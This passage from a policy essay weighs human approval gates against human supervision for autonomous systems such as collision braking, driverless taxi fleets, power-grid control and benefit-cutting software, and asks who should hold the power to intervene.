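The left side is the extra loss that approval prevents, and the right side is what approval costs. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 actions, an approver catches 70 per cent of the errors and a watcher 40 per cent, and each delay for approval costs €1. Approval then prevents an extra loss of 0.001 × (0.7 − 0.4) × *L* = 0.0003*L* per action, so it is worthwhile once the average error costs more than about €3,333. If the average error costs €1,000, approval saves 30 cents per action and costs €1; if the average error costs €10,000, approval saves €3 for the same €1.

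The threshold rises quickly when approvers get tired, reaching €10,000 if they catch only half the errors. If they catch no more errors than the watcher does, the switch is better whatever an error costs.

The model omits mistaken interventions and the wages of both people. It treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, although in a fire each minute may do more harm than the last. It also holds *g* constant, but approvers seem to catch less as the number of requests grows.

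An average loss can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster, such as a software fault that stops every car in a city at once. If the company bears the losses from delay while other people suffer from the errors, it will tend to prefer a switch even when a gate would be better overall. Finally, the model covers only the actions a system takes. When a system fails to act, an approver has nothing to approve, but someone watching the street might notice.

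Many organisations can combine human approval with supervision, because their systems take both low-stakes and high-stakes actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight, with a person monitoring most of what a system does and approving decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers approval more appropriate for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision for actions that a person may be too slow to approve one by one.

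### Four systems

**Collision braking.** When a car has to brake within a second, a person would catch almost no errors in time, so neither a gate nor a switch works. A gate would also delay the braking until after the impact. The third premise therefore fails, and the braking should run without a human on the loop. People can still set its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within limits fixed by law, as Baum and Laux suggest, and engineers can review the braking afterwards. The same car may need a human on the loop for its other functions.

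**A fleet of driverless taxis in a disaster.** In an earthquake or a city-wide blackout, thousands of cars can meet the same unforeseen problem at once. Requiring approval for each car creates a queue, as happened in San Francisco. A person who can redirect the whole fleet needs to make only a few decisions and has minutes to make them. Of the four systems, this one has the strongest case for a human on the loop.

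She can't simply stop everything, though. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley want emergency plans to allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and a public that depends on driverless vehicles. If many residents no longer own cars, suspending the fleet could strand them in the path of a wildfire. The cars also need a safe way to respond when no instructions can reach them. A US government advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended in 2024 that transport planners prepare "break-the-glass" plans for such emergencies.

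Different tasks in a power-grid control room need different degrees of human control. Automatic relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, too fast for an operator to intervene. Software can balance supply and demand while an operator watches, ready to override it. Reconnecting districts after a blackout happens in steps with time between them, so an operator could approve each one.

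An energy-industry practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) would begin with a human in the loop and move some functions to a human on the loop as confidence in the system grew. That seems prudent if the confidence comes from testing and not just from a lack of incidents.

The operator also needs accurate instruments. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the reactor core. Staff intervened and made the accident worse by letting the core become uncovered.

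A human on the loop is not enough when software decides to end someone's benefits. If the payments stop unless an official objects, an official who is too busy to review the case can leave the claimant without money for rent. Requiring an official's approval keeps the payments going until she gives it. Continuing to pay is the closest thing to a safe state.

The formula usually supports a gate here as well. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, each wrongful cut causes €5,000 of harm, and approval costs €40, including the extra payments made while the case waits. With the same catch rates as before, approval prevents an extra €75 of loss per case.

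But an official who routinely clicks "approve" would not achieve those catch rates. She needs time to read the file, contact the claimant and give reasons. According to Green, decisions that call for individual discretion should remain mainly with people, and an agency should not use an untrustworthy algorithm for them. By that standard, Michigan should have withdrawn its software rather than just adding reviewers. Officials should also report repeated errors to someone who can change the system, much as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests for a radiologist who repeatedly has to correct a diagnostic program.

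### Who should hold the power to intervene?

The company's own staff are the obvious choice because they know the system, have the tools and can see the whole fleet. But the company loses money whenever its service stops, so an employee may find it harder than a fire chief would to suspend the fleet.

Passengers can see what is happening inside the vehicle and react without waiting for a remote link. Most Americans say they want to be able to take manual control, but an untrained or drunk passenger who grabs the wheel at speed could kill somebody. A pull-over button would give passengers much of what they need. On a shared bus, one frightened passenger could still delay everyone else by pressing it, so the operator should be able to speak to that passenger and resume the trip once the danger has passed.

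Rescuers often know most about the emergency because they can see where the hoses run and which road the ambulances need. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the driverless-car industry with their work, which strengthens their claim to proper controls. But if police officers could stop any car remotely, they could use that power to detain its passengers. It seems safer to let rescuers move vehicles at the scene and close a defined area, with every order recorded for a court or regulator to inspect.

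Public authorities are better placed to decide about a whole fleet because they can weigh the interests of pedestrians and residents who have no contract with the company. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed but least empowered people in this field. City governments could order a company to move its cars out of a flood zone or suspend its service, but they are usually too slow to deal with a single car. A mayor might also misuse this power by keeping people away from a protest, so the law should limit when and for how long she can use it.

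None of the four should have all the power, and their instructions may conflict. One solution is to let a passenger, an employee or a rescuer tell a car to pull over safely, but let only trained staff and rescuers send it somewhere else. At a fire, the rescuer's instruction should outrank the company's because she can see the road.

The car's software may also reject an instruction, as Waymo's can. If it can reject any instruction, nobody can override it when it is wrong, but if it must obey a remote employee, her mistake could send the car into a cyclist she can't see. A reasonable compromise would let the software block a remote instruction to drive on but not an instruction to pull over. If the car still won't move off a railway crossing, someone beside it needs a way to move it by hand.
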